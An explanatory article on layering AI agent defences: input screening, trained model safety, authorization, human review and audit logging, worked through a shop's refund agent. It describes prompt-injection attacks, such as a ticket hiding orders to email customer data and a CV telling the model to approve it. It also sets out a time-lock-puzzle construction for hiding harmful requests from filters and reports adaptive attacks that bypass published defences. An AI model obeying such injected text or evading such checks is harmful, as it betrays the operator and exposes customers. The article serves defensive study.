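# Input Safety Checks, Access Control, Audit Logging and Human Review as Separate Layers of AI System Security

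## The path of a request and the checks placed on it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can cause actions. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and handle office work. An agent reads text that strangers wrote and acts with its operator's authority, so operators filter its input, choose models trained to behave safely, control who may do what, keep records, and have people review decisions. People often group these safeguards under "guardrails" or "AI security", but they do different jobs, and an operator who has installed one still lacks the others.

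A request can do more harm when the model has access to tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

An online shop might run a customer-support agent that can read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and send email. Customers reach it through the shop's website, and support staff use it from an internal console with wider permissions. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent domain-specific, meaning that it has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for them, and cannot access the internet or run arbitrary code. Because the agent's range is narrow, the shop can list what it should be able to do.

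### From sign-in to record

| Point on the path | Check | Question |
|---|---|---|
| The user signs in | Authentication | Who is asking? |
| The prompt arrives | Input moderation | Is this content acceptable? |
| The model reads the prompt with retrieved text | Model-level safety | Will the model behave? |
| The model proposes a tool call | Authorization | May this identity do this to this resource? |
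| The model proposes a tool call | Action check | Does this action fit the request? |
| Before the call runs, or afterwards | Human review | Does a person agree? |
| The call runs | Audit log | What happened? |

Suppose a customer signs in and asks for a refund because her kettle arrived cracked. The shop's systems tie the session to her account, but the agent handling her request needs an identity too. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends building each agent as a distinct principal, an identity with its own keys or certificates. Identity and access management (IAM), the systems that issue identities and credentials and enforce permissions, therefore has to track both the customer's identity and the agent's for each refund.

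Her message then goes through input moderation, usually a classifier that checks for prohibited content or signs of an attack. Some systems also admit or reject requests based on their meaning, which could be called semantic admission, though no standard defines the term.

Next the application fetches her order and her earlier tickets. It should also check authorization at this point, before the model sees anything. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute advise operators to limit the query to the user's own permissions and filter the results before they reach the model. Operators could instead use the system prompt, their standing instructions to the model, to tell it to show users only what they have clearance to see. This is weaker because a user can talk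 the model out of following the instruction. Rittenhouse and Johnson say that if a person cannot pull up a record through the normal interface, the agent acting for that person should not be able to either.

The model now receives a single stretch of text containing the shop's instructions, the customer's message, the order record and the old tickets. Whether it refuses a harmful request or follows the shop's instructions depends at this point on its training. This is model-level safety, which is a tendency in the model's output and not a separate component that an engineer could inspect or switch on.

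The model requests the refund through a tool call that names a function, an order number and an amount, and ordinary software receives the call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) uses the term "action boundary" for the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources, and does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if a monitor blocks it there. Several checks can run at this boundary. Authorization software can confirm that the order belongs to the customer's account and that the amount is within the agent's limit. An action check, which is a classifier or a second model, can compare the proposed call with the conversation to see whether the customer asked for a refund for this item. A business rule may then require a person to approve the refund. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50, and note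 that either an attack or an honest mistake can break such a rule.

Human review can also come later. The Australian Signals Directorate lists live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval of decisions, and auditing and reversal after the task ends.

Finally, the payment system sends the money and an entry is added to the log. A chat transcript is a poor record. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want the log to include which documents the system retrieved, the arguments of each tool call, policy decisions, approvals, the model version and the outputs of any detectors. Without these, an investigator may be able to see that a refund went out but not why.

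### Principles from 1975

Most of the ideas behind these checks are older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds authorizations and "thus the unit of accountability". Audit later links actions to the principal. If authentication identifies the wrong principal, the error carries through to authorization and audit, however well they work. The glossary also includes an early version of the approval button called a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment.

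The same paper lists eight design principles, on a page that Levchenko (2017) reprints in *CSE 127* for a computer security course. Under one of these, least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a limit on the damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even when nobody attacks the system. The support agent would have a refund tool with a cap, no access to payroll data, and permissions that expire when the task ends.

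Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". For agents, this means the system needs a dependable way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company's support-ticket agent relies on cached authorization decisions. An attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component, uses the stale permissions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

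Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it has granted an exception. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone, who complains, while a faulty mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Engineers now say that a system with fail-safe defaults "fails closed", meaning that it denies the request when a check breaks or cannot decide. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson regard denying tool calls by default as the most critical pattern in agent security.

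The principle of separation of privilege requires two keys, as a bank deposit box does, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection. Requiring a manager to approve a large refund applies this principle. The principle of compromise recording says that a system unable to prevent a break-in should at least record it reliably. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) bases its audit component on compromise recording and treats the component as a primary part of the design rather than a fallback.

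Agents make the old principles harder to apply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares them with phone apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can set out the permissions in advance. The least privilege for an agent's task is unknown until the user describes the task. An agent that has to comment on one issue in a code repository needs write access to one comment box, but if the user next asks for a summary, it needs different access. The problem is smaller for the shop's agent because it has few tasks, but "refund the orders affected by last week's delay" still leaves the right set of permissions open to interpretation.

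### The confused deputy and prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

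The code that wrote the output had been correct until the compiler received its extra permission, so Hardy could not blame it. The compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would use its own token for the statistics and the user's token for the debugging output.

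Like the compiler, the support agent takes directions from outsiders while holding authority that isn't theirs, in this case the shop's authority to pay refunds. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text. In the indirect form, as Microsoft (2025) describes it, the text reaches the model inside material it processes for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. At the shop, the text would most obviously arrive in a support ticket.

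Prompt injection works because language models do not separate instructions from data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by passing user data in a form that the database can never interpret as a command. A language model, however, predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. Training it to favour some passages over others only overlays a distinction that the technology lacks. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will fully remove the flaw. The article advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to build systems that can tolerate it. It also favours a proposal to lower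 the model's privileges to those of whichever party's text it is processing.

A complete ban on new instructions would not work either. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents often have to follow directions they come across, such as a tool's documentation, which is meant to change their behaviour. A useful instruction differs from an attack in its source and in how much it changes the agent's behaviour, and current systems have difficulty establishing the source.

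### Fixed rules and estimates

Checks can also be deterministic or probabilistic. A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, such as requiring that the order belong to the account and that the refund not exceed the price. A probabilistic check makes an estimate, as when a classifier scores a message for signs of attack. Its false negative rate is the share of bad cases it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of good cases it blocks. Input moderation, model-level safety and most action checks are probabilistic, while authorization is normally deterministic.

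Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a check that is right 99% of the time falls well short of a fixed rule, because an attacker can search for the remaining 1%. Ordinary customers run into a classifier's blind spots by chance, but attackers can keep trying until they find one and then use it again. Engineers can sometimes prove that conventional software will always enforce a policy, but no one can prove this for a language model.

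Hong and colleagues examined each security and safety requirement in three benchmarks that simulate domain-specific agents, including a customer-service one. Fixed rules could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple checks, mostly on the inputs to a tool. One benchmark's airline agent could cancel a flight that the passenger had already taken, because the rule against it was only in the prompt. In the customer-service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a requirement from 52% to 20%. Both models are old by now and later ones may well do better, but a lower failure rate would still not be a guarantee. The 74% probably overstates what fixed rules can enforce in general, since it comes from narrow agents with written policies. In the same team's review of 80 agent benchmarks, 85% stated no requirements precise enough to verify.

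Fixed rules can also fail, because someone has to write the right ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended. For example, rules about accounts and amounts would not stop a $30 refund to the correct account for a kettle that was never broken.

Recent designs therefore combine the two. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) applies fixed rules where the policy is unambiguous and reserves the more resource-intensive semantic analysis for actions whose risk depends on context or purpose. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) relies on a deterministic monitor for its security guarantee, reserves human approval for what the monitor cannot decide, and treats guardrails (probabilistic filters) as noise reduction. In one of its tests, adding guardrails cut the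 rate of successful attacks from 3.9% to 0.3% but did not improve the worst case.

Defence in depth means using several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure exposes the whole system. It works to the extent that the safeguards fail for different reasons. Two classifiers with similar training may well miss the same message, in which case the second adds little. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that defences that work well in isolation can still fail when an attack runs through several stages, for instance from a retrieved document to a summary and then to a tool call.

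### Five test cases

The following cases all involve the shop's agent. They differ in who is at fault, if anyone, and in whether anything about the request looks wrong.

- **(a) Harmful content.** A customer, signed in to a genuine account, asks the agent for instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
- **(b) Hidden instructions.** A ticket that looks like a complaint also contains text addressed to the model, telling it to send other customers' details to an outside address. The employee who opens the ticket has done nothing wrong.
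- **(c) A stolen credential.** A thief signs in as a member of the support staff and asks for order look-ups and modest refunds, in the words and amounts that staff use every day.
- **(d) The wrong batch.** An employee asks the agent to refund the orders that a late delivery affected. The agent picks the wrong dates and refunds several hundred other orders. There is no attacker.
- **(e) The insider.** An employee with every right to look up customers asks the agent one ordinary question after another, and over some weeks copies out much of the customer database.

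## Screening inputs before the model runs

An input check passes a request on, rejects it or sends it for closer review. Operators can buy these checks as part of a gateway, software that relays traffic between an application and its models, or run their own classifier.

### How the check decides

Pattern rules are the simplest method. Kong's *AI Prompt Guard* gateway plugin checks user messages against regular expressions (search patterns for text) that the operator has put on an allow list or a deny list. A rule runs almost instantly, and anyone can see why it fired. But it matches only wording, and no list can cover every phrasing of a malicious request. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such lists with a filter that searched a model's output for a fixed set of secrets. The output filter stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks because the set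 of secrets was finite and known.

Embedding similarity gets closer to meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The operator writes some example prompts, and the gateway stores their vectors. When a request arrives, the gateway computes its vector x and compares it with each stored example e, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

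similarity(x, e) = (x · e) / (|x| |e|)

The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The operator picks a threshold above which two texts count as a match. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail*, the documentation for another gateway, defines three modes, with a threshold of 80% in its examples:

| Mode | A request passes if |
|---|---|
| Deny | it matches no denied example |
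| Allow | it matches at least one allowed example |
| Hybrid | it matches no denied example and at least one allowed example |

Deny mode lets through anything unlike its examples, so a new kind of attack gets in. Allow mode blocks anything unlike its examples, which makes it a fail-safe default in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, but a customer who describes her broken kettle in an unusual way may get an error message. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy*, which covers a similar product, recommends running new rules in a detection-only mode first, so that the operator can check the logs for false positives before blocking anyone. Because scores for the same prompt can differ between languages, it also recommends testing the embedding model in the languages users write and combining the policy with other controls.

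A trained classifier learns to distinguish attacks from ordinary requests using labelled examples of both. It estimates the probability that a request is an attack, and the application blocks anything above a cut-off, often 0.5. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 has versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, far fewer than the models it protects. The most expensive option is a language model as judge, where the operator prompts a large model to read and rate the request.

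In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) compared classifiers with a judge on 47,611 test examples. They also included Jev, a commercial model trained to output probabilities for automated decisions, in the comparison. The results below use a cut-off of 0.5.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Benign inputs flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 90.8% | 14.3% | 46 ms |
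| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 93.2% | 10.0% | 44 ms |
| Jev | 64.9% | 4.8% | 191 ms |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 17.1% | 13.0% | 3,890 ms |

These figures are probably worse than a shop would see. The researchers combined four benchmarks, including disguised attacks and harmless prompts that resemble attacks, and did not tune the cut-off to the material. Most of the attacks were instructions embedded in other content. Even so, a default setting that works on one kind of traffic can fail badly on another, and the operator gets no warning when it does.

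### Does the request belong here?

Semantic admission goes beyond moderation by checking whether a request fits the system's purpose. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a customer-support agent with a check that rejects mathematics homework. Such requests are harmless, but the business has no reason to pay for answering them.

Many products use a single mechanism for moderation and admission. Kong's *Use AI Semantic Prompt Guard plugin to govern your LLM traffic* sets up a workplace IT assistant whose allowed subjects include network troubleshooting and documentation writing. Its deny list includes malware, which is a moderation matter, and "Content unrelated to work, such as entertainment or dating", which is an admission matter. Scope rules like these suit a narrow agent but would be of little use for a general assistant, where almost any subject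 is legitimate.

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, treat admission as a separate decision with its own stage. Their system surrounds a small language model of the kind that organisations run on their own hardware. The admission stage answers the question "May this request enter the system?" in a fixed order:

1. If the request matches a list of benign informational patterns, the system admits it immediately.
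2. Otherwise, the system rejects the request if it matches a pattern rule for harmful requests or if Prompt Guard 2 flags it.
3. If nothing has fired, the system admits the request.

Only admitted requests move on to later stages, where the system chooses how to handle them, looks for supporting documents and checks the answer before release. The system records each decision in a Decision Trace, with the rule or score behind it. The trace includes decisions to admit a request, which an investigator will want if the request later turns out to have been an attack.

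SafeShield checks the benign list first, so a mistaken match there skips both attack checks. In Kong's policy, by contrast, a match on the deny list overrides any match on the allow list. SafeShield also admits unfamiliar inputs if they trigger nothing. Although its admission question is broad, its signals concern only harm and attacks. In one sample record it passes a question about the capital of France, so the shop would have to add its own test of scope.

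Zhou and colleagues tested the filtering on 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts, with both input and output checks running. The system blocked 88% of the harmful prompts and allowed 89.5% of the benign ones. The same model without protection refused 69% of the harmful prompts and allowed 98.5% of the benign ones. The protection therefore stopped more harmful prompts but also rejected about nine more benign ones in every hundred. In a broader test the team built, the system handled 195 of 240 harmful or adversarial requests correctly, or 81%.

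Other designs combine content checks with checks of a different kind. Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)*, propose a single enforcement point modelled on the web application firewall, which inspects web traffic for known attack patterns. The authors work for NeuralTrust, a security vendor, so the proposal comes from a company with an interest in the market. Its separation of layers is still useful:

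| Layer | What it examines | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Volume and source of traffic | A bot submits thousands of tickets |
| Access | Identity, role and permitted tools | A customer tries to use a staff tool |
| Syntactic | Format and encoding | An order-number field contains database code |
| Semantic | The meaning of one message | A customer asks how to make a dangerous chemical |
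| Context | The conversation and the user's behaviour over time | Several harmless-looking requests add up to a harmful one |

The access layer has to catch a polite, well-formed request from someone without permission, because nothing in the wording would cause the semantic layer to flag it. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues consider the context layer the hardest to build, because analysing the history often requires another language model. In their design, the admission phase checks identity, rate limits and basic syntax, while SafeShield's admission stage checks content. A buyer offered "admission control" should ask which of these checks it includes.

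### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a good detector is usually wrong when it blocks a request, because most requests to a shop are benign. Suppose the shop receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are malicious. Its input check catches 95% of the malicious requests, or 950, and wrongly blocks 1% of the benign ones, or 9,990.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
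| Benign | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are correct, or about 8.7%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are malicious, c the share of those that the check catches, and f the false positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

Even a perfect catch rate would raise the share of blocks that are correct to only 9.1%. Reducing false positives helps much more. With the catch rate still at 95%, a false positive rate of 0.05% would make about 66% of blocks correct.

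The numbers in the example also favor the detector. When Lan and colleagues set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of benign inputs, the best one caught 12.5% of attacks. Attacks made up 88% of their test set, so a far larger share of a detector's alarms would be correct there than at a shop, where attacks are much rarer.

The effect of a false alarm depends on what the shop does next. If it refuses flagged requests, 9,990 honest customers get an error message. It could instead pass those requests to a slower, more accurate check, but this helps only if the second check is good. Lan and colleagues sent the inputs their detectors were least sure about to the GPT-5.5 judge. To miss only 1% of attacks, they had to send it more than 91% of all inputs, and the combined system then blocked over 40% of the benign ones. They had set the judge to miss as few attacks as possible, and at that setting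 it flagged nearly everything.

### The case for screening

Anthropic has shown that two-stage screening can work at large scale. Its Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should prevent. According to *Exstill* (2026), Anthropic trains the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. The first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

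*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that replaces a single large classifier run on all traffic. A first stage that needs little compute examines everything and escalates anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms because its flags do not lead directly to refusals. In an early version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The production version uses a linear probe as its first stage, a very small classifier that reads numbers the main model already computes while generating its answer. This version used less than a fortieth of the compute needed to run one large classifier on everything, and refusals fell to 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attacker found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions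 about weapons of mass destruction.

*Exstill* reports that Anthropic's system adds roughly 1% in computing overhead. It also reports that a probe at Google DeepMind passes about 8% of traffic to a larger model, and that together they perform better than the larger model alone, at about a fiftieth of its cost. OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers to choose what its slower reasoning-based checker examines.

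Screening can take little compute, but its main advantage over the other layers is that it can stop prohibited content before the model processes it. Authentication happens earlier but does not examine content, and refusals and action checks happen only after the model has processed the request.

An input check can stop a request before the model acts on it only if the operator makes the model wait. OpenAI's agent-building toolkit runs input checks in parallel with the model by default, according to its *Guardrails* documentation. This saves time, but the model may already have run a tool by the time a check flags the input. An operator whose agent can send money should choose the blocking mode, which starts the model only after the check has finished.

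Anthropic's results also support screening more than the input. Testers had found attacks on the first version that were easier to recognise once the model began to answer, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier. It assesses the prompt and then keeps assessing the response in light of it. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half as many per query. The classifiers cover a narrow subject, dangerous weapons, where the boundary is fairly clear, so there is little reason to expect the same error rates from a filter that looks for dishonest refund requests.

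### What an input check misses

Much of what the model reads arrives after the user's message has been checked. The shop's agent fetches old tickets and order notes, which that check doesn't cover. By default, Kong's semantic policy checks only the user's latest message, though an operator can extend it to earlier turns and other roles. Input checks in OpenAI's toolkit run only for the first agent in a chain. OpenAI advises developers who need every tool call checked to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

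An operator can also screen retrieved text, but this is harder than screening prompts because harmless documents can contain instructions too. In *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), a set of defences flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved content, mostly text with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) argues that a detector for indirect injection must be tested on instructions embedded in a host document, because its score on bare instructions doesn't measure how well it detects indirect injection.

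OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. Filters that sort inputs into malicious and ordinary usually miss these attacks. Recognising one is like recognising a lie, and the filter often lacks the information it would need. For example, a customer's message that her refund never arrived can read the same whether it is true or false, and only the payment records can show which it is. OpenAI recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do, for instance by having ordinary software cap the refunds a customer can receive.

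A detector may also give a very low score to an attack it misses. In the eBay study, the larger Prompt Guard model gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of about 1%. An application that takes low scores as evidence of safety would then have a false reason to trust these attacks. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that agents run on, avoids this by limiting what a semantic finding can do. A finding can send a request to a person or block automatic approval, but it cannot grant a permission that the request lacks. Input checks could follow the same rule, so that passing one never counts as authorization.

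Harm can also be spread over several messages. Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Firewall*, tested Llama Guard 3, a Meta classifier that rates each message separately, on 50 attack conversations of this kind. It blocked 2% of them. The team's own system, in which a second model reads the whole conversation, blocked 78%. That system needs up to four extra model calls per turn, and it refused 8% of harmless prompts, while Llama Guard refused 3%. Llama Guard did better on another set of conversations that escalated step by step, blocking 86%, presumably because some of the later messages looked harmful by themselves.

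Text is also poor evidence of who wrote it. Guida and colleagues included 16 probes in which the user claimed authority to get a restricted answer. Llama Guard blocked 6% of them, and the team's own system blocked 75%. Their system treats claims of authority as unverified and blocks those that look manipulative, but it accepts ordinary professional claims as plausible and cannot check whether any claim is true. At the shop, a message from someone who says she is the regional manager should not change her permissions, which should come from the account she signed in with.

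### Why no fast filter can catch everything

Better training data will not necessarily close these gaps. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no efficient prompt filter can work. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- The filter is outside the model. Its designers can send the model prompts and observe the answers, but the filter does not have full access to the model's internals when it runs.
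- The filter runs much faster than the model. The authors consider this realistic because an operator with an equally powerful filter could use that filter in place of the untrusted model.
- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. Otherwise it could succeed by rejecting everything.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take little time to set but a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers working in parallel.

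A standard puzzle begins with two large secret primes, p and q. Their product n is public, along with a random number r and a large number t. The task is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

which means squaring r, squaring the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without p and q has to do the squarings one after another. The person who set the puzzle has a shortcut. Knowing p and q, she can first reduce the exponent 2^t to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1), a much smaller number, and get the same answer in a few steps.

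In the proof, an attacker sets a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. After some further processing, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. To hide them, the attacker uses a program that writes innocent prompts by making a random choice at each word. The attacker replaces the random bits behind those choices with the disguised ones, so the resulting prompt reads like any other innocent prompt.

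The model in this construction reverses the process. It works out which bits produced the prompt, spends the time needed to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A much faster filter cannot solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones. If it rejects the attacker's prompts, it must reject innocent prompts about as often, which would contradict the assumptions.

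Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions of this result. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, the result holds for every filter that runs in polynomial time, which covers practically any filter someone could build. Another theorem applies to output filters when the harm in an answer is itself hard to compute.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any model in use behaves this way. Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may be contrived. They reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite an Ethereum smart contract flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case before it was used to steal over $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to call a filter complete, but it is weaker evidence of how often filters fail today.

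A fast filter may still catch most of the attacks that people actually send. The main theorem does not cover checks that use the model's internals, as Anthropic's probes do, or filters as powerful as the model, though such filters would need a lot of computing power. Controls on actions, such as a $50 limit on refunds, still apply however well the attacker has hidden the request. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) therefore goes too far when it states that researchers have proven guardrails will always be vulnerable, if it means every possible guardrail. Its practical advice is sounder. It recommends treating these filters, like web application firewalls, as a safety net for known attacks and not as a substitute for a secure application.

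Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for the majority.

### The five cases at the input

**(a) Harmful content.** Input screening suits this case best. Moderation can reject the request for a dangerous chemical because the content is prohibited, and an allow list can reject it because it has nothing to do with orders or refunds. The two checks use different criteria, so the request may fail one even if its wording gets it past the other.

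**(b) Hidden instructions.** The employee's request to open a ticket is harmless and should pass the check. The hidden text enters later, when the agent reads the ticket. The shop could also screen the ticket earlier, when the attacker submits it through the website. Screening at both points would give the shop two chances to notice the text, provided that the two scans use different classifiers.

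**(c) A stolen credential.** The thief's requests have the same words and amounts as those of real staff, so a content check has nothing to detect. The context layer that Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose would also monitor timing and other patterns of use, and might detect a change. That signal would come from the thief's behaviour and would not depend on the text of the requests.

**(d) The wrong batch.** The employee makes a legitimate request in ordinary language. No input check could catch the error, because it occurs later, when the agent chooses the dates.

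**(e) The insider.** The employee is allowed to ask each question individually. A stateless check like SafeShield's examines each request separately, so it can't track how many customers she has looked up. Checking whole conversations would help little if she starts a new one each morning. The shop would need a running count for her account, which requires identifying her and keeping records for weeks.

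## Safety behaviour trained into the model

A request that passes the input checks reaches the model together with any text the application has fetched. The outcome then depends on how the developer trained the model.

### Refusals and ranked instructions

A model first learns to predict the next token across a large amount of text. At that stage it will continue instructions for making a poison as readily as a recipe, because the training does not reward it for declining. Developers add safety behaviour in later rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations with the responses they want, including refusals of harmful requests and full answers to requests that only sound harmful. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and people or other models score them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers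 that determine its output, to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Developers use much the same method to train a model to rank instructions by source. Chat software marks the source of each piece of text, such as the operator's system prompt, the user's message or the result of a tool call. The developer writes training examples in which these sources conflict. The model scores highly for following the operator over the user, and for treating instructions in retrieved content only as information. At the shop, a well-trained model should keep to the refund policy when a customer asks for an exception, and ignore a line in an old ticket that tells it to email a stranger.

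Both kinds of training only shift the probabilities of the model's responses, without adding a rule that software checks before the model answers. A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time still complies 0.1% of the time, and rewording the request may change that rate considerably. An operator can make the model always choose its most likely next token, which removes the randomness but not the sensitivity to wording. The source markers have the same weakness, because the model has only learned how much weight to give them. This remains true even if an application stops users from entering genuine markers by encoding any they type as ordinary text.

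### Why a database can do better

Databases once had a similar problem. A badly written application builds its database command by pasting in whatever the customer typed as a surname. If the customer types a piece of SQL, the language of database commands, the database may run it. A parameterised query prevents this. The application sends a command with a gap in it, such as

SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?

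and sends the surname separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the gap, so the customer's text can only be a value to compare with other surnames. Someone who types a command gets an empty result.

A prompt does not separate instructions from data. David C of the NCSC describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in her CV telling the model to approve it, and the model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as one sequence of tokens. Developers can also mark where the data begins and ends, which makes attacks harder but, like training, does not separate the data from the instructions.

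David C therefore describes the model as an inherently confusable deputy. Capabilities would have fixed the confusion in Hardy's compiler, but he sees no equivalent fix for a language model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

### What the inseparability theorem proves

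Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this argument into a theorem. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. It concerns a model's control decisions: whether to refuse, whether to authorise a tool call, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory. A model has the property if two untrusted inputs with the same meaning for the task always produce the same control decisions. Write s for the trusted instructions, u and u′ for two untrusted inputs, and C for the probabilities of the various control decisions. Then

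if u and u′ have the same meaning, C(s, u) = C(s, u′)

The model may refuse a customer's request because of its content, but not because of its spelling or any gibberish added to it.

The proof has three steps:

1. Instructions and data use the same words, and the model turns a given word into the same vector whatever its source. If the model's representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, no method can always tell from a representation which kind it came from. When both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.
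2. The model has to use the untrusted text in order to answer it, so that text also enters the computation behind the control decisions.
3. People can write the same request in endlessly many ways, and training covers a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those examples does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

These steps show that training examples alone cannot prove that the property holds. Pant and colleagues then conclude that the property must fail, but this does not follow, because a model may behave correctly on an input that nobody tested. For example, a model that refused every request, though useless, would satisfy the definition even with the same shared vocabulary and finite training.

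In the first step, Pant and colleagues also assume that a model's representations of trusted and untrusted text still overlap when it makes a decision. By then, the representation of a word reflects its position and surroundings, so the two kinds of text might have become distinguishable. They support the assumption with measurements from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the two kinds of text were furthest apart in an early-middle layer and closer again in later ones. But the statistic they used measures how different two distributions are, and it can take a moderate value even when the distributions do not overlap.

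The definition also fits prompt injection poorly. Adding a plainly worded order to email the customer list changes a ticket's meaning, so the definition lets the model treat the two versions differently. A model that obeyed every injected order, however worded, would have semantic-faithful control. Pant and colleagues' notion of "same meaning" covers changes of encoding and meaningless additions. They would need a broader one to conclude that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible.

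In the paper's experiment, two small models refused the harmful requests under all five attack techniques, and only the length and wording of their answers changed. The paper accepts that this does not strictly violate the property, but cites earlier research in which meaningless additions did turn refusals into compliance. Its practical advice still holds despite these objections, because the theorem does not cover systems in which separate software decides on tool calls, and operators can build such systems today.

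### Injection tests in 2026

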